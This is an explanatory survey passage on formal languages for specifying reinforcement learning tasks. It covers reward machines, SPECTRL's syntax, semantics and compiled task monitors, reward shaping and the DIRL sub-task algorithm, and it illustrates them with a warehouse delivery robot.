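# Programmatic and domain-specific languages for specifying reinforcement learning tasks

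## Tasks, rewards and languages for describing them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behavior to increase its total reward. The reward is usually the agent's only information about the task. Someone has to specify it, and an instruction like "fetch this, then go there, and stay out of that area" is hard to express as one number per step. Researchers have therefore designed or borrowed small formal languages in which a person can write the parts of a task separately, and software then turns them into something an agent can learn from.

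The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. In the version that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, use, it has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

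G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Under the Markov assumption, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Many ordinary tasks break this assumption. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) defines a task as non-Markovian when success depends on what happened before, so that its reward function has to map whole histories of states to rewards. Whether a task is non-Markovian therefore depends partly on what the designer put in the state.

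### A delivery robot and its reward

Take a robot in a warehouse. It must collect a parcel from shelf A or shelf B, take it to the dock, and never enter the walkway, where people are. Let the state be the robot's position on the floor. A first attempt at a reward might be:

- +10 on reaching the dock, which ends the run
- −w for every step in the walkway
- 0 otherwise

The best policy under this reward is to drive straight to the dock without a parcel. The robot's position does not show whether it has been to a shelf, so the designer has to add a bit to the state, "carrying" or "not carrying", and give the reward of 10 only when the robot is carrying. If crossing the walkway should make a run count as a failure regardless of how it ends, the state needs another bit to record the crossing. Each new clause in the task tends to require more additions like these.

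The penalty w is harder to set. Suppose γ is 0.95, and a short cut delivers the parcel at step 20 but spends steps 9, 10 and 11 in the walkway, while a detour delivers at step 40 and stays clear. After discounting, the bonus is worth 3.58 on the short cut and 1.29 on the detour, and the three walkway steps subtract about 1.80w. With w = 1, the short cut wins, 1.79 against 1.29, and the optimal policy breaks the rule on every run. The detour wins once w passes about 1.3. A very large w can also fail, because the robot's wheels may slip. If the detour carries a 5% chance of one step in the walkway at around step 20, the expected penalty is about 0.018w, and beyond w ≈ 72 the robot does best by staying parked. The rule "never enter the walkway" doesn't determine which value between 1.3 and 72 to use, and moving a shelf would shift both ends of that range.

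In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured how hard it is to find suitable penalty weights as requirements are added. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and keeping its energy from running out 99% of the time. They trained an agent on every combination of seven weights per penalty, ranging from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. Of the 49 agents trained with two requirements, 2 met both and still navigated well, but none of the 343 trained with all three requirements did. A finer grid might have found a setting that worked, but few engineers could search one because each setting takes a full training run to test.

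Published reward functions have gone wrong this way. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated the returns that nine reward functions from the driving literature assign to two simple trajectories. Seven of the nine give a higher return to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite danger, that a heavy collision penalty can trap the learner in a policy of not moving. All eight research teams that described their design process to them had tuned the reward by trial and error.

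Results from 2026 show the same trade-off in different systems. In *TherapyGym* (2026), which trains therapy chatbots, removing the safety penalty raised the rate of safety violations from 0.13 to 0.43, while weights of 0.2 and above frequently destabilized training. A weight of 0.1 worked. In *RLVP* (2026), a penalty with no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero on every random seed. In the spacecraft-docking experiments of *SCoCaT* (2026), a bonus for being in the goal corridor partly offset the penalty for breaking a speed limit there, and the agent learned to enter the corridor despite breaking the limit.

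Even a well-balanced reward may be too rare to learn from. Suppose that random driving finds a shelf in one run out of a hundred, and from there finds the dock one time in a hundred. Only one run in ten thousand then earns the bonus, and every other run that avoids the walkway scores zero. Such a reward is called sparse, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still counts sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles in the field. They can hinder learning even on tiny maps. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents on a 9×9 grid crossed by a line of lava with one gap, and rewarded them only for reaching the goal. After three million steps, the average success rate was 76%, and one of the ten runs had learned essentially nothing. By then, agents failed mostly because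 they ran out of time without finding the gap, and less often because they died in the lava.

### Reward shaping

The usual remedy is reward shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards to guide learning. Careless shaping changes the task. The standard example is a simulated bicycle from 1998, whose designers rewarded it for driving toward a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a simple numerical example. Every step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and each step in the right direction earns an extra 3. A step forward followed by a step back then earns a total of 1, and the agent can repeat the pair forever but collect the goal reward only once.

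Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a number, roughly how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory of n steps the extra rewards, discounted like all others, add up to

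(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the start state. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to every policy's return from a given start state, so the ranking of policies does not change. An agent that goes round in a loop may still collect some positive shaping rewards, as Bahrpeyma points out, but it cannot raise the total by doing so. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some decision process unless one assumes more about the process.

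Potential-based reward shaping can change which policy is optimal if final states have nonzero potential, which is easy to overlook. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which a run can end with a reward of either 0 or 100. If the ending worth 0 has a potential of 1,000 and the ending worth 100 has a potential of 10, the agent prefers the ending worth 0 for any γ above 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops removes the problem.

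For the delivery robot, a natural potential is minus the number of steps left to drive. Before the pick-up, the robot must drive to the dock by way of whichever shelf makes the trip shorter. After the pick-up, it drives straight to the dock. The potential needs the "carrying" bit because the number of steps left from a given position depends on whether the robot already has a parcel.

The theorem concerns the best policy and does not cover how quickly or safely an agent learns it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using Φ as the learner's first estimate of how good each state is. This estimate can be poor. On the lava map, Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared a potential based on walking distance around the lava with one based on straight-line distance. Both have the right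 form. Walking distance sped up learning, while straight-line distance gave no clear benefit over no shaping and raised the share of early training runs that ended in lava from 23% to 53%. This is partly because final states have zero potential, so when all other potentials are negative, a fatal step earns an immediate positive shaping reward. They also tried a plain bonus for progress, without the cancelling term, and none of 20 runs learned the task.

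The theorem does not cover many rewards in current use. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies reward code written by large language models and notes that nothing requires this code to take the potential form, so it comes without the theorem's guarantee. For example, a bonus on every step can make it worthwhile for the agent to prolong a run. Even correct shaping addresses only the sparse signal, and the designer still has to supply the memory and choose w.

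### What a language adds

A person who writes a reward for the delivery robot knows that the job has two stages, that either shelf will do and that one area is off limits. The finished reward function hides this structure, which a task language would keep visible. Toro Icarte and colleagues pointed out that somebody always has to program the reward, yet the agent normally gets it as a black box, so it can query the reward's value but cannot use its structure.

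Any formal language has a syntax, the rules that determine which expressions are well formed, and a semantics, the rules that give each well-formed expression a meaning. A small example comes from SPECTRL, a language for building tasks out of sequences, choices and constraints, which Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, introduced. Its predicates, true-or-false tests on a single state, have this syntax:

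b ::= p | (b₁ ∧ b₂) | (b₁ ∨ b₂)

A predicate b is either a basic test p or two predicates joined by "and" (∧) or "or" (∨). With basic tests for the two shelves, (at_A ∨ at_B) is well formed, but (at_A ∨) is not because it lacks a second predicate. The user provides a function that computes each basic test from the state, and the semantics defines the truth of every larger predicate from the truth of its parts. For example, b₁ ∧ b₂ is true in a state exactly when b₁ and b₂ both are.

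The delivery task concerns a whole trajectory, so specifying it requires a way to describe sequences of states. Temporal logics do this with operators such as "eventually" and "always". In temporal logic, the task is that the robot eventually reaches A or B, eventually reaches the dock after that, and is always outside the walkway. A finite automaton has a fixed, finite set of internal states and moves between them according to the input it reads. Four states are enough for the robot's task: looking for a parcel, carrying one, delivered, and failed.

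The automaton's state also serves as memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues attach rewards to the automaton's transitions and call the result a reward machine. They show that a reward that is non-Markovian in the environment's states becomes Markovian once the agent also observes the machine's current state, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. According to *DeepDFA* (2026), most research on non-Markovian rewards has taken this approach of building a better state rather than inventing new algorithms.

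A general-purpose language such as Python can express any reward that a computer can calculate, including rewards that depend on history if the programmer writes code to track it. But software can determine very little about an arbitrary Python program without running it. A domain-specific language is a small formal language for one kind of problem, which gives up generality so that software can analyze its programs. If the only ways to combine sub-tasks are "then" and "or", a compiler can list the sub-tasks, build the automaton and assign partial credit automatically.

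A finite automaton cannot count without limit, so a reward machine cannot express "drop off as many parcels as you picked up" unless someone caps the number. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, get around this by writing rewards in a richer language that has its own memory. Another limitation is harder to avoid: reward machines, regular expressions and temporal logics all start from a fixed set of true-or-false statements about the state, as *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) describes. On a real robot, somebody has to write or train the detector that decides whether "at the dock" is true, and if the detector is bad, the reward will be bad even if the specification is flawless.

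### Success, behavior and environment

A task language can describe what counts as success, how the agent may behave, or which environments it trains in. Rewards often mix these. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 driving papers and were confident that 13 had rewards that included advice about how to drive, such as staying near the center of the lane or not changing lanes. They examined eight of the 13 closely, and none of the eight explicitly separated the advice from the outcome it was meant to serve. An agent trained on such a reward can follow the advice even when doing so makes the outcome worse.

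A description of success maps a finished trajectory to a pass/fail result or a score. For example, "A parcel reached the dock and the robot never entered the walkway" describes success without specifying the route. A description of behavior constrains the agent's choices as it makes them. A partial program, for instance, might fix the order "go to a shelf, pick up, go to the dock" and let the learner choose the shelf.

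The walkway rule can be a condition of success or a limit on behavior. As a condition of success, it makes any run that enters the walkway a failure, but the robot may enter it many times while learning. As a limit on behavior, it prevents the robot from making forbidden moves, which protects people during training but requires someone to know in advance which moves to forbid. In an intermediate approach by Roy and colleagues, the designer states how often an event may occur, say in at most 1% of steps, and the training algorithm raises or lowers the penalty weight until the policy complies. The designer doesn't have to search for w, but a 1% limit still allows the event to happen occasionally.

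The environment is also part of the task. Jothimurugan and colleagues define the goal of learning as finding the policy most likely to satisfy the specification, and that likelihood depends on where runs start and how the environment responds to the agent's actions. A scenario program describes the environment by defining a distribution over floor plans, shelf positions and moving people. A robot trained only on floors where both shelves were stocked may have a success rate of 99% but not have learned what to do when shelf A is empty.

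## A task language built from sequence, choice and constraint

Jothimurugan and colleagues presented SPECTRL at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. They designed it for users who know the high-level steps of a task but do not want to program the movements. Such a user might want a drone to fly to a spot, take a photograph and come back without hitting a building or running out of battery. A policy sketch would only name these steps, while a SPECTRL formula also defines when each one is complete, so the language's compiler can turn the formula into a reward. Researchers still use the language. *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (2026) states its tasks in the original grammar, and *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) is about improving SPECTRL formulas automatically.

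### Grammar and meaning

SPECTRL's predicates test single states. A specification φ describes a whole trajectory, and there are four ways to build one:

φ ::= achieve b | φ₁ ensuring b | φ₁; φ₂ | φ₁ or φ₂

Each has a simple true-or-false meaning:

- "achieve b" is true if b holds in at least one state of the trajectory.
- "φ₁ ensuring b" is true if φ₁ is true and b holds in every state.
- "φ₁; φ₂" is true if some step splits the trajectory into a first part that satisfies φ₁ and a second part that satisfies φ₂.
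- "φ₁ or φ₂" is true if at least one of the two is.

The delivery task then takes one line:

(achieve (at_A ∨ at_B); achieve at_dock) ensuring off_walkway

The specification no longer includes the penalty weight w or the "carrying" bit. The position of "ensuring" determines when the constraint applies. If the user attaches it only to the second sub-task, as in "achieve (at_A ∨ at_B); (achieve at_dock ensuring off_walkway)", the robot may cross the walkway on its way to the shelf but not on its way from there to the dock. It may also pass shelf A, cross the walkway, return to shelf A and then drive to the dock, because the second sub-task can begin at the second visit.

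### From true or false to a margin

The most direct reward for a formula is 1 for a run that satisfies it and 0 for any other run. The expected reward then equals the probability of success, but the reward is as sparse as the dock bonus was. SPECTRL therefore also has a quantitative semantics, which gives each formula a margin, a number that is positive exactly when the formula is true.

The user supplies the margins of the basic tests. For reaching a point, Jothimurugan and colleagues use 1 minus the distance to the point, where distance means the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. For avoiding a region, they use the distance to the region, which is zero inside it. The rest follows by taking minimums and maximums:

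- b₁ ∧ b₂ has the smaller of the two margins, and b₁ ∨ b₂ the larger.
- "achieve b" has the largest margin that b reaches in any state.
- "φ₁ ensuring b" has the smallest number among the margin of φ₁ and the margins of b in all states.
- "φ₁; φ₂" has the smaller of the margins of its two parts, at whichever split makes that number largest.
- "φ₁ or φ₂" has the larger of the two margins.

Suppose the delivery robot gets within 0.4 meters of the pick-up point at shelf A and within 0.7 meters of the dock, and comes no closer than 0.5 meters to the walkway. The three margins are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, and the run's score is the smallest of them, 0.3. A more precise pick-up would therefore not change the score.

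This makes the margin a poor measure of progress. Suppose shelf A and the dock are 10 meters apart and shelf B is farther away. A robot that stays halfway between shelf A and the dock is 5 meters from each, so both margins are −4 and the run scores −4. A robot that completes half the task by visiting shelf A, then gets only one meter closer to the dock, has a dock margin of −8, so its run gets a lower score of −8.

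Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, used the margin of a whole formula directly as the reward. Their language, truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), describes finite trajectories, and they used it to train a Baxter robot to place toast. Because the margin depends on the entire trajectory, the learner receives it only at the end. Jothimurugan and colleagues object that such a margin is computed in hindsight over every possible split of the trajectory, whereas an agent in the middle of a run needs to know which sub-task it is on.

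### Compiling a formula into a task monitor

The SPECTRL compiler turns the formula into a task monitor, an automaton that records which sub-tasks are done and by what margin. It stores the margins in real-valued variables called registers. Reward machines have no registers, and in the original work on them, the user writes the automaton by hand.

The compiler builds the monitor from the innermost parts of the formula outward. "Achieve b" becomes two monitor states joined by a transition that the monitor can take whenever b is true, plus a register that stores the margin of b at that transition. "Ensuring b" adds a register that starts at infinity and keeps the smallest margin of b so far. For a sequence, the compiler connects the end of the first monitor to the second with a transition that can be taken only if the first sub-task ended with a positive margin. For "or", it merges the starting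 states of the two monitors.

The delivery robot's monitor has the states "looking", "carrying" and "delivered", plus a bookkeeping state that the compiler inserts between sub-tasks. Register x₁ stores the shelf margin, x₂ the dock margin and x₃ the closest approach to the walkway. In the "delivered" state, the reward is min{x₁, x₂, x₃}. If the user had written "achieve at_A or achieve at_B" instead of "achieve (at_A ∨ at_B)", the same runs would satisfy the formula, but the monitor would have a separate "carrying" state for each shelf.

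The learning algorithm works on an extended state (s, q, v), made up of the environment's state, the monitor state and the register values. At each step, the policy chooses both a movement and a monitor transition, which may be to stay in the current monitor state. The policy has to choose the transition because a sub-task could often count as done at several moments. When the robot first comes within range of the shelf, its margin might be 0.1. If the policy moves on to "carrying" at once, x₁ is 0.1 and the whole run can score at most 0.1. If it first uses two more steps to drive closer, x₁ might be 0.6. The policy also picks a branch of an "or" by choosing a monitor transition.

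Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a trajectory satisfies the formula exactly when some series of monitor choices along it gives a positive reward. They use a separate small neural network for each monitor state, so the network for the "looking" state can learn to drive to a shelf and the one for the "carrying" state can learn to drive to the dock. After training, the agent keeps the monitor as its memory.

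### Partial credit

So far, a run that does not reach a final monitor state has a reward of minus infinity. The compiler replaces this with a shaped reward. If a run ends in a non-final monitor state q, its reward is

R_s = max α + 2C_u(d_q − D) + C_l

The first term measures how close the run came to leaving q. It is the largest value of α since the run last entered q, where α is the largest margin at each step among the conditions for moving to another monitor state. The depth d_q is the length of the longest path from the monitor's starting state to q, and D is the greatest depth in the monitor. C_u is an upper bound on the absolute value of α, and C_l is a lower bound on the reward of any run that ends in a final state. Runs that end in a final state keep their original reward.

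Take C_u = 10, C_l = −10 and D = 2. The hovering robot never picked anything up, so it ends at depth 0 with a closeness of −4:

−4 + 20 × (0 − 2) − 10 = −54

The robot that visited the shelf but stayed 9 meters from the dock ends at depth 1 with a closeness of −8:

−8 + 20 × (1 − 2) − 10 = −38

This reverses the order that the plain margin gave. Since α lies between −10 and 10, runs at depth 0 score between −60 and −40, runs at depth 1 between −40 and −20, and finished runs above −10. A run that gets deeper into the monitor therefore never scores lower than a shallower one, although the two can tie at the boundary.

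A finished run scores above every unfinished one, even if it broke a constraint in the final stage. A robot that picks up the parcel properly and then cuts across the walkway to the dock reaches "delivered" with x₃ = 0 and scores 0. A robot that stays off the walkway but runs out of time a few meters short of the dock scores below −20. A run that finishes without breaking the constraint still scores highest, but a learner may find the shortcut first.

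The compiler scores whole runs, which suits algorithms that compare complete trajectories. For common algorithms that need a reward at each step, Eappen and Jagannathan (2022), in *DistSPECTRL*, suggest giving a reward equal to the full score on the last step and zero before that. This ranks the runs in the same order, but the learner again gets no signal until the end.

### What the experiments found

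In their 2019 experiments, Jothimurugan and colleagues used a simulated robot that moves on a plane with limited fuel and some random noise in each movement. A run lasts 40 steps, and a square obstacle lies between the start and the first target. Their seven tasks were:

- reaching one target
- reaching it without running out of fuel
- going there and back
- visiting either of two targets and then a third
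- visiting three, four and five targets in order, as three separate tasks

They compared SPECTRL with the TLTL reward and with constrained cross-entropy, an algorithm for learning under constraints.

The reported success rates were at least 97% on every task. All five training runs came close to 100% on the first five tasks, and four out of five did on the longest two. The plotted averages leave out the best and worst runs, so a single failed run would not show up in them. Constrained cross-entropy did worse when the task had a fuel limit as well as an obstacle. TLTL performed comparably on some of the shorter tasks, at least in some runs, but did poorly on sequences of three or more targets. Those routes pass the starting point again, and the TLTL policy had no memory to tell the two visits apart.

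SPECTRL had two advantages over competing methods, the monitor's memory and the shaped reward. Jothimurugan and colleagues tested the shaped reward by training SPECTRL without it, and found that the learner made no progress unless it happened on a policy that finished the task. They did not test the memory separately, but Eappen and Jagannathan later did so with teams of agents. They trained teams on the same shaped reward but hid the monitor state from some teams' policies. On four of six tasks, the teams without the monitor state never succeeded, while the teams with it succeeded in 87% to 99% of runs. On the other two tasks, the teams without it succeeded in 91% and 95% of runs.

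The second test environment was cart-pole, in which a cart has to balance an upright pole. The task was to move right and then back while keeping the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. SPECTRL learned this task faster than TLTL, and constrained cross-entropy did not learn it.

Jothimurugan and colleagues also plotted the number of sample trajectories needed as the sequence grew from one target to five, and concluded that SPECTRL scales well with the size of the specification. But it struggled with longer tasks in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), where an agent had to cross a map of 16 rooms in up to five stages, visiting one of two rooms and then a third in each stage. None of the older methods, including SPECTRL, scaled beyond the second of the five tasks. The paper attributes SPECTRL's difficulty to treating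 the whole task as one learning problem, with no high-level planning. The paper's own method, which trains a separate policy for each sub-task on an abstract graph, learned all five tasks.

Teams of agents are also difficult to handle, because a single monitor for N agents, each at any of K stages, needs on the order of K^N states. Eappen and Jagannathan gave each agent its own copy of the monitor, reducing the total to about N × K states. With eight agents in the video game StarCraft 2, 87% of runs succeeded with separate monitors and none succeeded with a single central monitor.

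### Margin and probability of success

Jothimurugan and colleagues guarantee that their shaping preserves the best policy only in deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. They prove that if one run has a higher reward than another before shaping, it also does afterwards. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, a deterministic policy always produces the same run, so preserving the order of runs also preserves the order of policies. When outcomes are random, a policy can produce many different runs, and the learner compares policies by their average reward. Shaping changes the size of each reward, so it can change which policy has the highest average.

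The margin can mislead a learner in the same way, even before shaping. Suppose the delivery robot can take a wide aisle or a narrow one, and it always reaches the dock with shelf and dock margins of at least 0.9.

- The wide aisle keeps it 0.9 meters from the walkway, but on one run in five a pallet blocks the aisle and the robot swings out into the walkway. The average reward is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72.
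- The narrow aisle keeps it only 0.2 meters away, and on one run in twenty the wheels slip over the line. The average reward is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.19.

The narrow aisle succeeds 95% of the time and the wide one 80%, but the wide aisle has almost four times the reward.

Shaping can make the error much larger. With the constants used above, suppose a careful policy succeeds on 90% of runs with a margin of 0.5 and stops 9 meters short of the dock on the rest, scoring −38. Its average is 0.45 − 3.8 = −3.35. A policy that always crosses the walkway on its way to the dock never succeeds but averages 0, so the shaped reward favors it over the careful policy.

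In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) say that a safe translation must ensure that every policy that is optimal for the new objective is also optimal for the original one. This must hold whatever the environment's transition probabilities are, because the learner does not know them. The aisle example shows that margin rewards fail this test. Alur and colleagues also prove that, with ordinary discounted rewards, no translation of "reach this" or "always stay safe" that works without knowing the transition probabilities can guarantee that a nearly optimal policy for the reward is nearly optimal for the task.

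Margins still have a practical advantage, as Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) showed in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one simulated robot to maximize its probability of success and another to maximize its expected margin. Both had to enter a blue and a green region every four time units. After 1,200 training episodes, the first robot never succeeded and the second always did. The first robot got no reward for almost satisfying the task, so its search was essentially random until it succeeded by chance, while the second could improve on near misses. With unlimited training, the first robot would have done at least as well as the second.

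Jones and colleagues also offer a proof that, under certain assumptions, the policy with the highest expected margin also has the highest probability of success. One assumption is that states deeper inside the goal region tend to have larger margins. But the proof varies only the chance of success and holds fixed how deep successful runs go, while policies can differ in both. If a robot can reach the middle of a large region 80% of the time or the edge of a small one 95% of the time, the first policy can have the higher expected margin, so the conclusion can fail even when the assumptions hold.

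Jothimurugan and colleagues have only experimental evidence that SPECTRL's reward shaping works well in a noisy environment. A user can check a trained policy by counting how many runs satisfy the original formula, since whether a run satisfies it does not depend on the reward.

### What the grammar leaves out

SPECTRL has no loops, so a task like "keep delivering until the shelf is empty" has to be written as a fixed number of deliveries in sequence. The shaped reward depends on this restriction because it uses the longest path to each monitor state, and a monitor with a loop would have no longest path.

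It has no conditionals either. The user can write "achieve (at_dock ∧ light_red); achieve at_bay" as one branch of an "or" and a green-light version as the other. But "or" leaves the choice to the agent, which may wait at the dock for the light it prefers. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues list conditionals and iteration as possible additions to the language.

The lack of negation matters little for single states, because the user can define any basic test, including "off the walkway". Forbidding a pattern of behavior is harder. To rule out "A and then later B", the user has to describe the behavior that is still allowed, which is a first stretch that avoids A followed by a second that avoids B. TLTL allows "not" in front of any formula, so the user can negate the pattern directly.

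SPECTRL's most serious omission is "and" between whole tasks. It can combine a task with a constraint on every state, but it cannot directly require two tasks in whatever order the agent chooses. In TLTL, "visit all n places in any order" is n short clauses joined by "and". An automaton for this task needs 2ⁿ states, one for each set of places the agent might have visited so far. In SPECTRL, the obvious formula lists every possible order and joins them with "or", which takes n × n! "achieve" clauses.

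A cleverer formula can be much shorter. *Optimal Regular Expressions for Permutations* (Molina Lovett and Shallit, 2018) studies the same problem for regular expressions, where concatenation and union play the roles of sequence and choice. Factoring out shared beginnings reduces the length to about 2.7 × n!. The shortest expression comes from choosing which half of the places comes first, then splitting each half in the same way. The paper proves that no regular expression for the task is shorter than this one, and that the length of this expression grows a little more slowly than 4ⁿ. The same method works in SPECTRL, with one "achieve" clause for each symbol.

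| Places | Automaton states | Clauses, every order listed | Clauses, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 18 | 15 |
| 5 | 32 | 600 | 190 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 36,288,000 | 95,760 |

For tasks with a fixed time limit, the missing constructs only make formulas longer. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) includes a proof that SPECTRL can express any task whose outcome is settled within a fixed number of steps, by listing the acceptable histories. But longer formulas can require many more neural networks, because the compiler creates monitor states for every "achieve" clause and each monitor state has its own network. Even with the best method, visiting ten places in any order would take more than 95,000 networks. Behavior trees avoid the listing with an operator for "at least k of these n".

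## Learning a task one sub-task at a time

SPECTRL's original learner has a separate network for each stage of a task, but it trains all the networks together, on one score per run. So a robot that cannot yet find a shelf gets no practice at driving to the dock. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues kept the language but replaced the learner with DIRL, an algorithm that turns the formula into a graph of sub-tasks, trains a policy for one sub-task at a time, and uses the measured success rates to decide which route through the graph to follow.

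### From a formula to a graph

An abstract graph is a directed acyclic graph in which each vertex stands for a region, or set of environment states. Each edge stands for a reach-avoid sub-task, which is to get from one region to the next while staying safe. A trajectory satisfies the graph if it visits the regions along some path from the initial vertex to a final vertex, and each stretch between consecutive regions is safe for the corresponding edge.

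DIRL builds the graph from the innermost parts of the formula outward, with one rule for each construct:

- "achieve b" gives two vertices and one edge. The initial vertex covers all states, the final vertex covers the states where b is true, and every stretch between them counts as safe.
- "φ₁ ensuring b" keeps the graph of φ₁ but tightens it. Every region except the initial one loses the states where b is false, and a stretch is safe only if b holds throughout.
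- "φ₁; φ₂" removes the initial vertex of φ₂ and draws edges from every final vertex of φ₁ to the vertices that came directly after the removed one.
- "φ₁ or φ₂" merges the two initial vertices and keeps the final vertices of both graphs.

For the delivery formula, (achieve (at_A ∨ at_B); achieve at_dock) ensuring off_walkway, the graph is a single path from "start" to "shelf" to "dock", so a planner has no routes to choose between. The "shelf" region contains the pick-up points of both shelves, and the agent must stay off the walkway along both edges.

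If the user writes "achieve at_A or achieve at_B" for the first part, the graph becomes a diamond. "Start" has edges to shelf A and shelf B, and each shelf has an edge to the dock. DIRL can train the four edges separately and compare the two routes.

Under the rule for sequences, a stretch on an edge that joins two graphs is safe if it obeys the constraint of φ₁ up to some step and the constraint of φ₂ after it. If only the second sub-task has the walkway constraint, the robot may leave the shelf and cross the walkway without going back, because the switch from φ₁'s constraint to φ₂'s can come after the crossing.

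Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a trajectory satisfies the formula exactly when it satisfies the graph. The graph has at most one more vertex than the formula has operators.

### Training inside the search

DIRL gives each edge e the cost

c(e) = −log P(e)

where P(e) is the probability that the edge's policy completes the sub-task safely. Adding costs along a path corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the cheapest path has the highest product. With fixed, known costs, Dijkstra's algorithm would find that path. It works outward from the start and always extends the cheapest path found so far.

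DIRL does not know the costs in advance, because an edge has no success rate until it has a policy. It also needs to know where each policy will start. A dock policy trained from random points around shelf A may do badly if the shelf policy always stops on the far side. DIRL handles both problems by training policies during the search:

1. Pick the unprocessed vertex with the cheapest path from the start.
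2. If it is a final vertex, stop and return the policies along that path.
3. Otherwise, run those policies and record the states in which successful runs enter the vertex's region.
4. Train a policy for each outgoing edge from the recorded states, and estimate its success rate by sampling.
5. Return to step 1.

Suppose training on the diamond graph would give these results:

| Edge | Success probability | Cost |
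|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Start to B | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| A to dock | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| B to dock | 0.50 | 0.693 |

DIRL first trains the two edges that leave the start. Shelf B has the lower cost, so DIRL trains the edge from B to the dock next and finds a complete path with a cost of 0.74. It continues because shelf A's cost, 0.105, is still lower than the dock's. It then trains the edge from A to the dock and finds a path with a cost of about 0.33. The route through A succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A learner that committed to B because it was easier to reach would have succeeded with probability 0.475.

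The search can also avoid some training. If the edge from B to the dock had succeeded 99% of the time, that whole path would have cost 0.061, less than getting to shelf A. DIRL would then have stopped without training the edge from A to the dock. Training that edge could not have produced a better path, because the product of the success rates along any route through A is at most 0.9.

In principle, an edge policy needs only a reward of 1 for completing its sub-task safely, but the DIRL experiments used a shaped reward at every step. This reward has two parts. The first is the margin of the target predicate, and the second is the safety constraint's margin when that margin is negative and zero otherwise. Because each policy has one target, the reward does not need the large depth bonuses that SPECTRL uses to rank one stage above another. The finished agent keeps track only of which policy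 it is running, and switches to the next one when it enters the next region.

### The bound on a whole path

By the theorem behind DIRL, the policies along a path ρ that ends in a final vertex satisfy the formula with probability at least exp(−c(ρ)), where c(ρ) is the sum of the edge costs. If a path has two edges that succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, their costs are 0.105 and 0.223, and the bound is 0.72.

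The proof multiplies conditional probabilities. The first policy succeeds on 90% of runs, and the second succeeds on 80% of runs that start from the states where those successful runs end. The chance that both succeed in turn is therefore exactly 0.9 × 0.8, even if the two sub-tasks are not independent. If the second policy's success rate had been measured from other states, the product could be too high or too low.

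The product is a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the formula, because a run may satisfy it in some other way. For example, the robot might miss shelf A but pass shelf B and then the dock by accident.

The theorem uses the true success probabilities, which DIRL can only estimate from a finite number of runs. It also doesn't guarantee that DIRL finds the best path. Dijkstra's algorithm is guaranteed to find the shortest path only when edge weights are fixed, and here an edge's weight depends on the states in which the agent arrives, which depend on the path it took. Jothimurugan and colleagues therefore describe the search order as a heuristic.

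### Rooms and a robot arm

The first test environment was a map of nine rooms in a 3×3 grid, with doors in some of the walls. The agent started in the bottom-left room and chose a speed and a direction at each step. One task was to visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room, and then the top-right room. The first two rooms were about equally easy to reach from the start, but walls blocked the direct way from the bottom-right room to the top-right one. A harder version added an obstacle on the way to the top-left room, so the better first choice was also the more difficult one.

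DIRL learned both tasks. Its competitors were:

- SPECTRL's original learner
- a learner trained on the TLTL margin
- QRM, which learns a separate value function for each state of a reward machine
- HRM, a hierarchical learner for reward machines
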